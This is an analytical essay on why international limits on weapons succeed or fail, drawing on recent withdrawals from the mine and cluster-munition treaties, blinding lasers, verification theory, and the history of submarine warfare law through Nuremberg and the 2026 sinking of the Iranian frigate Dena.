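A sceptic would say that those records are to be expected, since the states that joined were the ones that didn't need the weapon. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, reviewed attempts to limit weapons from antiquity onwards and concluded that a weapon's military value matters most to whether limits succeed. They found that most successful bans cover weapons that are not particularly effective. They also doubt that disapproval restrains armies in the heat of war, and think that fear that the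 enemy will retaliate in kind does.

Members of the two treaties gave up real weapons. Members of the Mine Ban Treaty, 36 of which had once produced mines, have destroyed more than 55 million mines, and members of the cluster munitions convention have destroyed 179 million submunitions. But many of these governments, especially in Europe, signed when they expected no major war at home, so their commitment went untested for years.

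Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 changed that. By December 2026 these states had left:

| State | Treaty | Joined | Exit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Cluster munitions | 2011 | 6 March 2025 |
| Estonia | Mines | 2004 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | Mines | 2005 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | Mines | 2003 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | Mines | 2012 | 10 January 2026 |
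| Poland | Mines | 2012 | 20 February 2026 |

Lithuania left the cluster munitions convention because Russia's war made its people feel insecure, according to Counter-IED Report's *Lithuania's departure from the Convention on Cluster Munition creates dangers*. The defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states similarly justified leaving the Mine Ban Treaty by saying that threats from Russia and Belarus had grown and that their forces needed freedom to choose their weapons. Finland's prime minister said the country faced no immediate military threat but wanted to prepare for a changed situation. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce mines.

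The geography of the withdrawals supports the sceptics. At the start of 2025, eight members of the Mine Ban Treaty shared a land border with Russia, and five have since left. A sixth, Ukraine, told the United Nations in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty for the duration of the war, and ICBL-CMC found increasing signs that Ukraine was using mines. The other two are Norway and Belarus, a Russian ally. Joining is still easy for states far from the Russian border. The newest members are the Marshall Islands, Tonga and Lebanon, and ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) puts the total at 162.

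Military need doesn't fully explain the withdrawals from the Mine Ban Treaty. Norway also borders Russia and stayed in. Latvia's armed forces advised against leaving in January 2024, and their commander said that more modern weapons could do the same job. Estonia's commander told parliament that December that there was no current need to withdraw. Finland's forces had written in 2022 that they did not see mines as a critical capability. All three governments left anyway, perhaps to reassure voters or to send Moscow a signal.

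The treaty also affected how states broke with it. Those that left gave notice and waited six months. Ukraine argued that Russia's invasion was a fundamental change of circumstances that entitled it to suspend its obligations. The other members rejected this, since the treaty has no provision for suspension and applies "under any circumstances". Ukraine still officially reports that it makes no anti-personnel mines, although volunteers there have advertised mines built to be dropped from drones. In 2025, Thailand accused Cambodia, another member, of laying mines along their border, and Cambodia denied it. Such denials suggest these governments still recognise the norm.

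Leaving brought few consequences, though. At least 47 countries condemned Lithuania's exit from the cluster munitions convention, and the ICRC, the international Red Cross body that oversees the laws of war, said no state had left a global humanitarian treaty before. Nine months later Lithuania left a second, the Mine Ban Treaty. The remaining members expressed only "regret" in their joint report, and New Zealand complained on behalf of several others that the wording was too weak. The United States also loosened its own limits on mines in December 2025, when its defence secretary lifted geographic restrictions and let commanders decide where to use types that deactivate themselves.

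On this evidence, the objection is strong on whether the rules last but weak on where they came from and what they contain. Smaller states and campaigns wrote these two treaties against the wishes of the strongest states that held the weapons. But states that come to feel threatened have often set the rule aside, and concern for their reputation has not been enough to stop them.

### Where weaker states' influence should show

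Coalitions should be most successful at setting norms on how weapons are used. If they set these norms, the belief that a weapon is wrong should first take hold among states that lack it or suffer from it, and should spread while the leader still objects. The leader should then start to explain, hide or limit its use, even without signing an agreement. If it keeps using the weapon openly and faces no noticeable consequences, the coalition's rule mainly constrains its own members.

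The terms of an arms-control treaty should depend heavily on the voting rules. We would expect a broad ban with few exceptions, but without some important holders of the weapon, where a majority can adopt the text, and a weak text or none where adoption needs consensus. The best evidence that weaker states set the rules would be a treaty containing terms that the strongest holder fought but later accepted unchanged, as Britain did with expanding bullets.

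Coalitions should matter least in export regimes, because states that don't supply a technology can't withhold it. Coalitions might still make sales embarrassing, as Textron found, or persuade a supplier to join them. Even on this view, buyers would be unlikely to set a regime's conditions against the main seller's wishes, so the absence of such a regime is only weak evidence against the view.

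## The case that the weapon itself decides, whoever leads

Sceptics of the mine and cluster munitions treaties suspect that armies give up only the weapons they can spare. M. W. Royse made the point more generally in a 1928 book on aerial bombardment, writing that the rules of war restrict a weapon "in inverse proportion, more or less, to its effectiveness". If Royse is right, governments decide whether to ban a weapon by how well it works. Which state leads and how well campaigners organise would matter little, and the leading state would get credit for a result it didn't cause.

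Royse's rule is easier to apply after the fact than before it. Armies largely kept gas off the battlefield in the Second World War, but it would be circular to infer from this restraint that gas was of little use, and then explain the restraint by that lack of use. A fair test needs opinions of the weapon from before governments made the rule governing it, and those opinions often differed from one government to another.

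Governments differed over the 1899 ban on dropping bombs from balloons. Britain refused to ratify it, and one of its senior commanders thought superior weapons could make up for a small army. By 1907 the British feared that aircraft would threaten their navy's supremacy, and they wanted to extend the ban. France, Germany and Italy had made more progress in the air and opposed the extension. Britain wanted a ban more because governments now took the weapon seriously. Royse's rule does not account for a weapon being more useful to some states than to others.

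### What makes a weapon hard to regulate

A longer list of properties comes from Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*. Watts, a law professor and US Army reserve lawyer, went through attempts to limit weapons from poison and the crossbow to nuclear bombs, and picked out six properties that seem to affect whether governments accept limits:

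- Effectiveness: governments rarely give up a weapon that can win a war or reach enemies that other weapons can't. Flamethrowers and other incendiaries reach soldiers inside fortifications, and they remain lawful against troops despite the suffering they cause.
- Novelty: the record is mixed. Officers readily accept a weapon that improves on a familiar one, and tend to distrust one with no obvious ancestor, such as the early submarine.
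- Deployment: a weapon that few armies have fielded is easier to ban than one that many have built into their plans.
- Medical compatibility: field hospitals know how to treat wounds from bullets and metal fragments, and most weapons that cause such wounds have escaped limits. Governments did agree to ban fragments that X-rays can't detect.
- Disruptiveness: weapons that threaten the existing military order attract bans that rarely hold. A church council condemned the crossbow, which let a peasant kill a knight, in 1139, and armies went on using it.
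- Notoriety: public revulsion makes limits more likely, and campaigners can create it, as they did with mines.

Disruptiveness matters most for the argument about leaders, because dominance in existing weapons apparently gives a state little control over new ones. The dominant state has the most to lose from a new weapon and may have plenty of influence to use against it, but according to Watts, few if any efforts to stop such weapons have succeeded. Britain, for example, had an enormous surface fleet but could not get submarines banned.

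The list's six properties have no fixed weights, so it can be made to fit almost any outcome. Poison, for example, is disruptive, which should make it hard to ban, but it is also notorious and its effects are difficult to treat, which should make it easy to ban. Watts accepts that a balance of properties decides such cases, and that politics, religion or personalities may outweigh all of them. Even when a weapon is hard to ban, it can be possible to limit its use.

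The list is more useful when applied before the outcome is known. In *Autonomous weapons* (2016), Watts applied it to weapons that operate without direct human control. He judged that governments were unlikely to accept a specific treaty soon, chiefly because nobody yet knew how effective the weapons would be. So governments may decline to regulate a weapon simply because they think it might turn out to be valuable.

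Mazanec's theory helps to explain how a weapon's properties affect a government's decisions. It adapts Finnemore and Sikkink's life cycle of norms to new weapons, but largely replaces persuasion with the self-interest of states, especially powerful ones. Modest norms should do better than ambitious ones, because states give up less by accepting them. Mazanec expected that limits on cyber warfare might never reach the stage at which governments rush to join, and that the limits most likely to succeed would merely apply the existing laws of war.

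This theory fits only partly with the view that a weapon's properties determine its norms. Those properties affect what every state wants from the weapon, but Mazanec gives more weight to what powerful states want. If the properties alone determined the norms, it would not matter which states were powerful.

### Acting before anyone has used the weapon

Jensen (2015), in *Emerging Technologies and LOAC Signaling*, advises governments against banning weapons before armies have them, even if widely deployed weapons are hard to ban. ("LOAC" is the law of armed conflict.) Jensen, also a law professor, argues that general principles, such as the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians, already establish what designers may build. Most successful bans came after armies had used a weapon and governments had seen the effects. An earlier ban rests on guesses about what the weapon will do.

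Jensen's first example is the balloon. The original proposal in 1899 was a complete ban on launching projectiles from the air, but delegates did not know how the technology would develop and settled for a five-year ban. In 1907 they renewed it until the end of the next peace conference. France, Germany and Russia did not sign, the First World War began before the conference could meet, and both sides bombed from the air. Jensen concludes that a ban on an effective weapon could not survive a major war, and that the delegates were wise to ask only for a pause.

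The first conclusion is sound, but the history of bombing weakens the case for relying on general principles. Those principles already existed when air forces destroyed whole cities in the Second World War. Governments did not formally agree on a set of rules for attacking targets on land from the air until 1977, and neither early regulation nor waiting protected civilians from bombing.

The best counterexample is the ban on blinding lasers. In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland proposed a resolution at an international Red Cross conference declaring that these weapons broke the laws of war. Most governments had never heard of them or took them for science fiction. The Red Cross held meetings of experts and published a pamphlet that compared lasers to the gas that had blinded soldiers in 1918. Advertisements for two laser weapons that could be used against people's eyes appeared in early 1995, making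 the threat harder to dismiss.

The United States probably led in the technology. Its army was developing at least ten laser weapons, according to a Human Rights Watch report that Watts cites, though these seem to have been meant mainly to disable enemy sights and sensors. In 1995 the Pentagon cancelled a programme and went from opposing a ban on deliberate blinding to supporting one. That October, governments added the ban to the United Nations convention on conventional weapons, before any state had deployed a blinding laser.

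The same review conference deadlocked over mines that autumn. When it resumed in 1996, it modestly tightened the existing limits on mines but did not ban them. The forum, the consensus rule and most of the governments were the same for both weapons, so much of the difference in results must come from the weapons themselves. Armies had millions of mines and had planned around them, while nobody yet depended on blinding lasers. This comparison is some of the strongest evidence that the weapon itself determines the norm, although it can't separate the effect of a weapon's usefulness from that of its deployment.

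The wording of the laser ban also helped. The ban covers only lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, so armies could keep their range-finders and the lasers that disable sensors, even if these sometimes blinded people by accident. The United States had insisted on that distinction. CNAS (2022) compares Watts's list with the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof's eight factors behind successful bans. Crootof expects narrow bans with clear limits to work better, and thinks weapons that offer the only way to achieve some goal are especially hard to ban. Blinding lasers gave armies little that they couldn't get from a permitted laser or an ordinary rifle. Two followers started the rule, but the United States, the strongest holder, got the exception it wanted, and no army has had much reason to break the rule.

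Other early rules have had less effect. Sawers finds that rules written before a weapon's first use tend to be vague and to restrain little. Drafters can hardly be precise about a weapon they have never seen used. The 1899 declaration, for example, covered balloons and "other similar new methods".

An exact rule can fail too. In 1868 governments met in St Petersburg and banned explosive projectiles weighing less than 400 grams. Nineteen states signed the declaration, but it applied only to wars among them, which left Britain free to use explosive bullets in its colonial wars. When Britain later developed the dum-dum bullet, it could argue that the ban did not cover it because the bullet expanded in the body without exploding. Critics replied that it broke the spirit of the declaration, and a second agreement was needed in 1899 to cover expanding bullets.

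Canfil (2026) argues in *Convergent Flexibility* that trying to remove ambiguity from a rule can make the rule harder to apply to new technology. If so, the vagueness that Sawers found may weaken a rule at first but help it later, when lawyers have to apply it to weapons its drafters didn't foresee.

### When inspectors can't tell a weapon from a tool

Governments that want a limit still need to know whether others are keeping it. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe studied how this problem varied across 24 technologies, from firearms and warships to cyber weapons. Nearly all these technologies have both military and civilian uses, so Vaynman and Volpe asked two further questions about each.

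The first is how easily an outsider can tell the military version from the civilian one, which they call distinguishability. It depends on what the technology looks like, how a country develops it, where and how the country deploys it, and how quickly the country could convert a civilian version. A battleship has heavy guns and armour that no cargo ship needs, but a plant that enriches uranium for power stations looks the same as one that enriches it for bombs. The less distinguishable a technology is, the more closely inspectors have to look.

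The second question is integration, meaning how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. The wider the use, the more an inspector might learn that has nothing to do with the agreement. An inspector at a drone factory might learn about other military drones and about commercial designs worth stealing, whereas one at a nuclear plant finds out little about the host country's tanks or aircraft. Governments therefore fear inspections more when a technology is widely used.

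Combining the two answers gives four groups. Some technologies changed groups as they developed, so the 24 technologies produced 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | 2 cases: long-range missiles from 1970, space technology until 1970. Few obstacles to agreement. | 16 cases, including warships, submarines, aircraft and tanks. Limits possible with few or restricted inspections. |
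| Hard to tell apart | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. Limits possible with close inspection or a narrow scope. | 5 cases: drones, cyber weapons, space technology from 1970, modern biotechnology, motor vehicles. Almost no agreements. |

Vaynman and Volpe call the group of hard-to-distinguish technologies with many uses the "dead zone". An agreement on these technologies needs inspections so intrusive that they would reveal too much. The only treaty they found in the group is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems.

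The United States and the Soviet Union led in long-range missiles in both 1964 and the early 1970s, but they agreed to limit them only in the later period. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze. The Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for its space programme, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and Moscow refused. By the early 1970s Soviet space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch centres, while the military missiles sat in underground silos, so American intelligence could tell them apart from a distance. Washington stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed limits. They had other reasons to want a deal by then, including a rough balance in their forces, but the change in the rockets removed the dispute over inspections that had defeated the earlier proposal.

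Space technology, by contrast, became harder to regulate. Early satellites did a few specialised jobs, and American analysts were confident that they could detect a bomb in orbit. From the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also damage it, and both armed forces and businesses came to rely on satellites. These changes help explain why later talks on anti-satellite weapons failed.

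The theory covers limits on having weapons much better than rules about using them. Other states may be able to observe an attack's effects without inspecting anyone's factories, so Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments facing a technology in the dead zone should try to regulate behaviour, although violations would come to light only after the damage. The lack of arms-control treaties on drones, cyber weapons and satellites therefore doesn't show that norms for their use are impossible.

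The totals also call for caution, because five cases are not many and it is hard to imagine governments agreeing to limit motor vehicles even if inspections were easy. Vaynman and Volpe looked for the effect of technology with other things equal, and they don't claim that it overrides the balance of power or domestic politics. Their groups explain which agreements governments could verify, but not whether any government wanted one or whose draft they signed.

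### Why leaders ask for limits too late

Concealment also affects whether a state that is ahead will want a limit. In *Controlling Tomorrow* (2019, revised May 2026), Canfil thinks secrecy is a large part of why governments so rarely restrict weapons that nobody has yet built. The usual explanation is that governments can't foresee the harm.

In Canfil's formal model, the first developer of a weapon hides its work so that rivals can't copy it. Rivals hide theirs too, so no one knows how far behind the others are. The first developer assumes it has time and sees no reason to bargain away its lead. By the time it learns that a rival has almost caught up, the weapon is usually close to deployment or already in service, and both are stuck in a competition that the first developer can't win. Canfil expects early limits to appeal only to unusually far-sighted states that suspect their lead will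 be short.

A simple calculation shows why the length of the lead matters so much. The figures are an illustration and do not come from Canfil's model. Suppose that a new weapon is worth 10 a year to the first developer while no one else has it. Once a rival has it too, the arms race and the added danger cost the first developer 4 a year. The government looks 20 years ahead, and a ban that everyone obeys would be worth zero. If the lead lasts L years, building the weapon is worth

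10L − 4(20 − L) = 14L − 80.

A ten-year lead yields +60, so the government should refuse a ban, but a three-year lead yields −38, so it should want one. The government breaks even with a lead of 80 ÷ 14, or about 5.7 years.

Now suppose the government thinks a ten-year lead and a three-year lead are equally likely. The average of +60 and −38 is +11, so it goes ahead, even though there is a 50 per cent chance it will regret doing so. It would accept a ban only if it put the chance of the longer lead below about 39 per cent. A leader that is optimistic about how slowly its rival will catch up can therefore reject a ban that would have served its own interests.

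If the rival catches up after three years, a ban would still leave the first developer better off by 4 a year for the remaining seventeen, or 68 in all. On these figures, the first developer would benefit from a ban however late it came. But the calculation leaves out that by then both sides have weapons to destroy, officers who have planned around them, and good reason to suspect each other of hiding a few.

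The other numbers depend on the weapon. If the harm from shared possession were only 1 a year, the break-even lead would fall to about 1.8 years, and almost any first developer would refuse a ban. If the harm were 10 a year, the break-even lead would rise to 10 years. Even a selfish leader should therefore be interested in limits on a weapon that is easy to copy and dangerous for everyone once it spreads.

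The explosive bullet seems to fit this argument. Russia's army had developed it, and the Russian government called the 1868 conference that banned it. Any competent arms factory could have copied the bullet, so Russia's lead was worth little. The atomic bomb shows how widely estimates of a lead can differ within one country. In 1945 General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years to build one. Many of the project's scientists expected it to take about four or five years, and it took four.

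Canfil supports the theory with new data on early agreements since 1850 and with two little-known cases, weather weapons and systems for launching weapons from the deep sea. Governments restricted both. American cloud seeding during the Vietnam War led to a 1976 convention, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Can Solar Geoengineering Be Used as a Weapon* (2024). The convention bars "military or any other hostile use of environmental modification techniques" to injure another member (quoted in Project Ploughshares, 2022). A 1971 treaty bans nuclear weapons and their launchers from the seabed beyond a coastal zone.

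Both agreements also fit Royse's older explanation. Rainmaking was unreliable, and its results were hard to tell from ordinary weather. Missile submarines could already hide nuclear weapons at sea, and the seabed treaty did not restrict them. Separating the two explanations would require a case in which a first developer expected a weapon to be very useful but sought a ban because it feared its lead would be short. The American offer in 1946 to give up the atomic bomb comes close, but the Soviet Union rejected it.

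### What to expect if the weapon decides

If this view is right, the rules should change little when a different state takes the lead but a lot when the weapon changes. Arms-control limits should appear when governments can check compliance without unacceptable drawbacks, and stall when military uses of a technology become harder to distinguish from civilian ones or the technology spreads through the economy. Drones, cyber weapons and satellites should have few limits on possession whichever state is strongest. An agreement with working inspections on any of the three would seriously weaken this view, as would two similar weapons ending up under very different rules because different states were ahead.

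On this view, norms about using a weapon depend on what an army gains by breaking them. Rivals would hold back from a weapon that had disappointed them or that the enemy could use in return, and they would take it up again when either condition changed. A leader's good example or a coalition's disapproval would have little effect on when they stopped or resumed. States that held back despite having the weapon, a clear use for it and little fear of retaliation would be evidence against this view.

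On this view, the largest supplier's control over exports should last as long as the technology is difficult to make and has few civilian uses. Once ordinary businesses sell the same engines, cameras or software, export controls should fail even if that supplier enforces them strictly. If other capable suppliers kept to the largest supplier's terms when they could profit by undercutting it, something besides the weapon would have to explain why.

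## Submarines: does the first large-scale user's practice become the rule?

Germany, the first large-scale user of submarines, sank merchant ships without warning in both world wars, and its main enemies ended up doing much the same. Yet the treaty rule against this practice is still in force, which is evidence against the idea that leading states set usage norms by practising them.

### The prize rules

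Lawyers call the nineteenth-century customary law on capturing merchant ships the prize rules, a "prize" being a captured ship. A warship that met a merchant ship had to signal it to stop and send officers aboard to examine its papers and cargo. If the ship belonged to the enemy, or was a neutral carrying war goods to the enemy, the captor put sailors aboard and sent it into port, where a prize court ruled on the capture. A captain who couldn't do that could sink an enemy ship, but only after getting everyone aboard to safety.

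A submarine could do very little of what the prize rules required. A German boat of 1915 had a crew of about thirty-five, so it had no sailors to spare for a captured ship, and it had no room for passengers. To stop a ship it had to surface, where it was slow and where one shell from a small gun could damage its thin hull enough to keep it from diving again. Submarines were useful because they could hide, and a captain who followed the rules gave up that advantage.

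Submarines could sink merchant ships without killing anyone in the right conditions. The British submarine E19 did this in October 1915, when it stopped and sank several German ore ships in the Baltic in a single day. The ships were unarmed and had no escort, and land was close. A submarine captain could not count on these conditions once the enemy started arming its merchant ships.

### Who wanted to keep submarines in 1899

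Russia's proposal at The Hague to prohibit submarines failed mainly because some states expected to need them. France, which had the strongest submarine force at the time, called the submarine a defensive weapon that no country should have to give up. The American delegate, the naval historian Alfred Mahan, wanted his country to remain free to use submarines. The Dutch considered the submarine a weapon for weak states, which could not afford battleships to guard their coasts. Britain and Germany would have accepted a ban if all the other naval powers did.

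Germany, which would become the first large-scale user of submarines, was willing to give them up at The Hague. The Dutch, whose neutral ships German submarines would later sink, helped to keep them legal. No one at the conference seems to have thought of the submarine mainly as a threat to trade. Governments discussed submarines again in 1907 and, as Jensen notes, left them to existing customary law.

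### Germany's campaigns, 1915 to 1917

In February 1915 Germany declared the waters around Britain a war zone. It said its submarines would sink enemy merchant ships there without guaranteeing the safety of those aboard, and that neutral ships entered at their own risk. Germany called this a reprisal for Britain's declaring the North Sea a military area and stopping food bound for German ports. A state that pleads reprisal concedes that its conduct would otherwise be unlawful, so at this stage Germany was claiming an exception to the prize rules, not a new rule.

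Mallison and Mallison, in *The Naval Practices of Belligerents in World War II*, defend the logic of the German position. They see the war zone as much like the British blockade, enforced with submarines instead of surface ships, and find no reason to think gunfire was more humane than torpedoes. But a blockading cruiser seldom had to fire, since most merchant captains stopped when ordered to, and it had room for the crew if it sank a ship.

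Britain responded by arming merchant ships and telling their captains to flee from submarines or ram them. Some merchant ships sailed under neutral flags. The navy also sent out "Q-ships", warships disguised as harmless freighters, which lured submarines to the surface and then uncovered their guns. These measures saved ships, but they made the prize rules more dangerous for submarine captains to follow, which strengthened the German argument for ignoring the rules.

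Among the neutral states, only the United States had much effect on how Germany used its submarines. In May 1915 a German submarine sank the British liner *Lusitania*, killing nearly 1,200 people, 128 of them Americans. After further sinkings and an American threat to break off relations, Germany promised first to spare passenger liners and then, in May 1916, to follow the prize rules generally. Norway, which had no comparable threat to make, lost about half its merchant fleet and some 2,000 sailors during the war.

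Germany's record after that second promise suggests that submarines could obey the prize rules. Late in 1916 German submarines were sinking about 300,000 tons of shipping a month while working largely under those rules. But the German naval staff calculated that sinking 600,000 tons a month would force Britain to make peace within five months, before American troops could affect the war. Germany began unrestricted submarine warfare, meaning attacks on merchant ships without warning or rescue, on 1 February 1917. Losses passed 850,000 tons in April, the month the United States entered the war. Convoys then reduced losses, and Britain didn't make peace.

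Germany thus held back for as long as it feared American entry into the war more than it valued the extra sinkings. The neutral United States could restrain Germany because of the army it could raise and the money it could lend, even though it did not lead in submarines.

### Britain tries to abolish the submarine

At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, Britain proposed abolishing submarines. Lord Lee, who presented the case, called the submarine "a weapon of murder and piracy" and insisted that Britain had no selfish motives. Arthur Balfour, who led the delegation, correctly predicted that navies would abuse it again under the stress of war. But Britain also stood to gain from abolition, because it had the largest merchant fleet in the world, depended on imported food and had a battle fleet that submarines threatened. The French, Italian, Japanese and American delegations all condemned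 Germany's submarine warfare but wanted to keep their own submarines.

The American delegation's advisers thought the public's sense of fair play would bring down any administration that tried to approve unlimited submarine warfare.

Elihu Root, a former American secretary of state, then drafted rules for the submarines that everyone was keeping. His draft applied the prize rules to them without exception. A submarine that could not capture a merchant ship in the prescribed way had to let it go, and anyone who broke the rules could stand trial as if for piracy, even if acting under orders. The signatories would also have accepted a ban, binding among themselves, on any use of submarines against commerce. When the Italian delegate suggested defining a merchant ship, Root replied that no term in international law had been better understood and that a definition would only confuse it.

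The two strongest naval powers wanted the resulting treaty, which also prohibited poison gas, but it needed ratification by all five signatories. It never took effect because France, which had submarines but was far from dominant at sea, never ratified it.

### The London rules

Britain tried again to abolish submarines at the London Naval Conference of 1930, this time with American support, and failed again. The governments settled for Article 22 of the London Naval Treaty, which held submarines to the same law as surface ships in dealing with merchant ships. No warship could sink a merchant ship "without having first placed passengers, crew and ship's papers in a place of safety", unless the merchant ship persistently refused to stop or actively resisted search. Lifeboats counted as a place of safety only if the weather was safe and land or another ship was near.

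Article 22 left out Root's piracy clause and his ban on commerce raiding, and stated the old custom more exactly. When the rest of the treaty was about to expire in 1936, governments kept Article 22 in force without a time limit as the London Protocol. Germany joined that November, the year after an agreement with Britain had let it build submarines again. Jensen puts the eventual number of parties at forty.

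Germany, the first large-scale user of submarines, had no part in drafting these rules. It was disarmed and absent in 1922 and 1930, and it accepted a finished text. The content therefore came from earlier practice for surface ships and from the two strongest navies, and was limited to what France and the other countries with submarines would accept. Germany influenced the rules mostly because the drafters wanted to prevent a repeat of its submarine campaign.

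The rules had one success before the Second World War. In 1937 Italy, without admitting it, was using submarines to attack ships bound for Republican Spain. Britain, France and several other states condemned the attacks as contrary to the London rules and agreed on patrols to hunt the submarines, and the sinkings largely stopped. The success was modest, because Italy was not fighting for its survival and the patrols belonged to stronger navies.

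### What happened to the rule in war

At the start of the Second World War, the prize code that Germany issued to its submarine commanders included the Protocol. On the first day of the war with Britain, one commander disobeyed orders and sank the liner *Athenia* without warning, and the German government denied responsibility. By 17 October 1939, just over six weeks later, commanders had orders to attack all enemy merchant ships without warning.

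Britain had expected this. A 1938 handbook allowed merchant captains to fire first if the enemy adopted a policy of sinking ships without warning, and later instructions said that the enemy had done so. As in the First World War, each side's precautions gave the other a reason to shoot sooner. In May 1940 Britain announced that it would sink every ship on sight in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway.

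Within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, the US chief of naval operations secretly ordered unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan. Because the order was secret, neutral ships got no warning, though hardly any besides Soviet vessels were sailing in the Pacific. American submarines went on to sink more than half of the merchant tonnage that Japan lost, and the policy did not bring down any administration.

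There is little sign that Washington was following Germany's lead, although the American campaign resembled Germany's. Japan, like Britain, was an island country that would starve without imports, and American submarines could reach its shipping lanes when American surface ships could not. A navy in that position would have been tempted by unrestricted submarine warfare whatever Germany had done in 1917. Some American naval planners seem to have settled on the policy before the war. The resemblance is therefore better evidence that a weapon's capabilities determine how it is used than that later users copy the first.

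Mallison and Mallison deny that the rule failed. They argue that ships that sailed in convoy, carried guns or reported submarines had joined the naval war and were no longer "merchant vessels" in the Protocol's sense. The lawyers who drafted the 1930 text had recorded that the term excluded a ship taking part in hostilities, and both sides' navies acted on a similar reading. Mallison and Mallison add that few ships stayed truly neutral. From 1940 Britain refused port facilities throughout the Commonwealth to any ship without a British warrant, which pushed neutral shipping into British service.

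This reading saves the rule from contradiction but leaves it with very little effect. The drafters denied protection to a ship "at the moment participating in hostilities", which fits a freighter firing at a submarine much better than one carrying wheat. If carrying cargo for a country at war is participation, the Protocol protects hardly anyone in the kind of war governments wrote it for. Root's refusal to define a merchant ship in 1922 badly weakened the rule by leaving room for this reading.

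Jensen accepts that both sides almost completely disregarded the Protocol, but holds that the older principle of distinguishing soldiers from civilians was enough to prevent the atrocities Balfour had foreseen. This claim is hard to accept, given that about 30,000 British merchant seamen died in the Second World War.

### Dönitz at Nuremberg

The International Military Tribunal at Nuremberg, the Allied court for surviving German leaders, tried Karl Dönitz, who had commanded Germany's submarines and later its whole navy. The judges had to decide whether unrestricted submarine warfare was a crime when their own countries had waged it.

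The judges did not hold Dönitz guilty for attacks on British merchant ships, because Britain had armed them and drawn them into the fighting. They did find that sinking neutral ships inside the zones Germany had declared was a violation. They reasoned that governments drafted the rules of 1922, 1930 and 1936 knowing that both sides had used such zones in the First World War, yet made no exception for them. Mallison and Mallison reply that this silence could just as well mean that the zones were lawful.

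The court also ruled on the *Laconia* order. In September 1942 a German submarine sank the British troopship *Laconia*, then found that it was carrying 1,800 Italian prisoners. The captain radioed for help without code and promised not to attack rescuers, and other submarines came to tow the lifeboats. An American aircraft then bombed the submarine while it was showing a red cross flag. The next day Dönitz forbade all rescue attempts, including giving food or water to people in boats. The judges censured the order's ambiguous wording but did not find that it was an order to kill survivors. They did find that forbidding rescue broke the Protocol, as Just Security's *Sinking Iran's Frigate IRIS Dena and the Law of Naval Warfare* recounts. The defence had argued that aircraft made rescue too dangerous, but the court answered that a commander who could not rescue the crew was not allowed to sink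 the ship.

Dönitz's lawyer sent written questions to Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had commanded the American fleet in the Pacific. Nimitz answered that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare there from its first day in the war. Citing his answer and the British order for the Skagerrak, the judges said that Dönitz's ten-year sentence was not based on breaches of the law of submarine warfare.

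The judgment kept the rule but imposed no penalty for breaking it. If the judges had treated wartime practice as new law, they would have acquitted Dönitz on these points. There was little evidence of the legal belief that customary law requires, since Germany had pleaded reprisal and the United States had kept its order secret.

A narrower rule, against killing shipwreck survivors, came out of the war with more force. In 1944 the crew of the German submarine U-852 spent about five hours machine-gunning survivors and wreckage from the Greek steamer *Peleus*, and a British court sentenced the captain and two officers to death. But even this rule was enforced only against the losing side. American forces killed Japanese survivors in boats and rafts after the Battle of the Bismarck Sea in 1943, and nobody stood trial.

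### What naval manuals allow now

The London Protocol has no end date, and lawyers still cite it. The ICRC's *The humanity compass* (2025) lists it among the texts that reaffirmed protection for merchant crews. Robertson, writing about American targeting policy, describes a gap between the Protocol and wartime practice that the US Navy struggled with in both its 1955 and 1987 manuals.

The current American *Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* (U.S. Marine Corps, 2022), shared by the Marine Corps, Navy and Coast Guard, deals with the gap by keeping the Protocol's words and adding exceptions. A submarine may sink an enemy merchant ship without warning if the ship is in convoy, resists search, persistently refuses to stop, or carries weapons beyond what it needs against pirates and terrorists. A ship that does none of this may still be attacked if it helps sustain the enemy's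 war effort. In that case the submarine must first provide a place of safety, unless doing so would put the submarine in imminent danger or "otherwise preclude mission accomplishment". The handbook repeats the 1936 wording about lifeboats almost exactly.

The last exception changes the rule considerably. Root and the judges at Nuremberg required a submarine captain who could not provide for a ship's crew to let the ship go, but the American handbook allows the captain to sink it if providing for the crew would keep the submarine from completing its mission. Germany's wartime argument is therefore now in the manual of a country that went to war partly over it, although the exception probably comes more directly from American submariners' own experience in the Pacific.

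Some of the older protection remains. The handbook forbids destroying civilian passenger ships at sea unless the enemy is using them for a military purpose or they refuse directions, which is close to what Germany promised in 1915. It also warns American commanders that some allies don't consider something a lawful target merely because it sustains a war effort.

Governments have had little occasion to test any of this with submarines since 1945. When Iran and Iraq attacked hundreds of merchant ships in the 1980s, they used aircraft, missiles, mines and small boats.

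### The sinking of the *Dena*

On 4 March 2026, during the American war with Iran, the submarine USS *Charlotte* torpedoed the Iranian frigate *Dena* about 20 nautical miles off Sri Lanka. The *Dena* was returning from a naval exercise in India. Sri Lankan rescuers saved 32 people and recovered 87 bodies, and about 60 more people were missing. Iran puts the death toll at 104, according to *Iran vows to avenge 104 sailors martyred in US torpedoing of frigate* (2026), a report by its state broadcaster, Press TV. Before this attack, submarines had sunk only three warships since 1945, according to Kraska's *The US Submarine Attack on the IRIS Dena Complied with the Law* (2026).

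The prize rules never protected warships, so the attack doesn't test the London Protocol. Iranian officials have stressed that the frigate was unarmed, most recently citing a recording described in Press TV's *'We are not armed'* (2026). That would make no legal difference, because a warship is a lawful target anywhere outside neutral waters. The law also did not require a warning, though Kraska reports that American forces twice warned the crew to abandon ship. Iran denies that any warning was given, and War on the Rocks calls the reported warnings unverified and unusual for a submarine attack.

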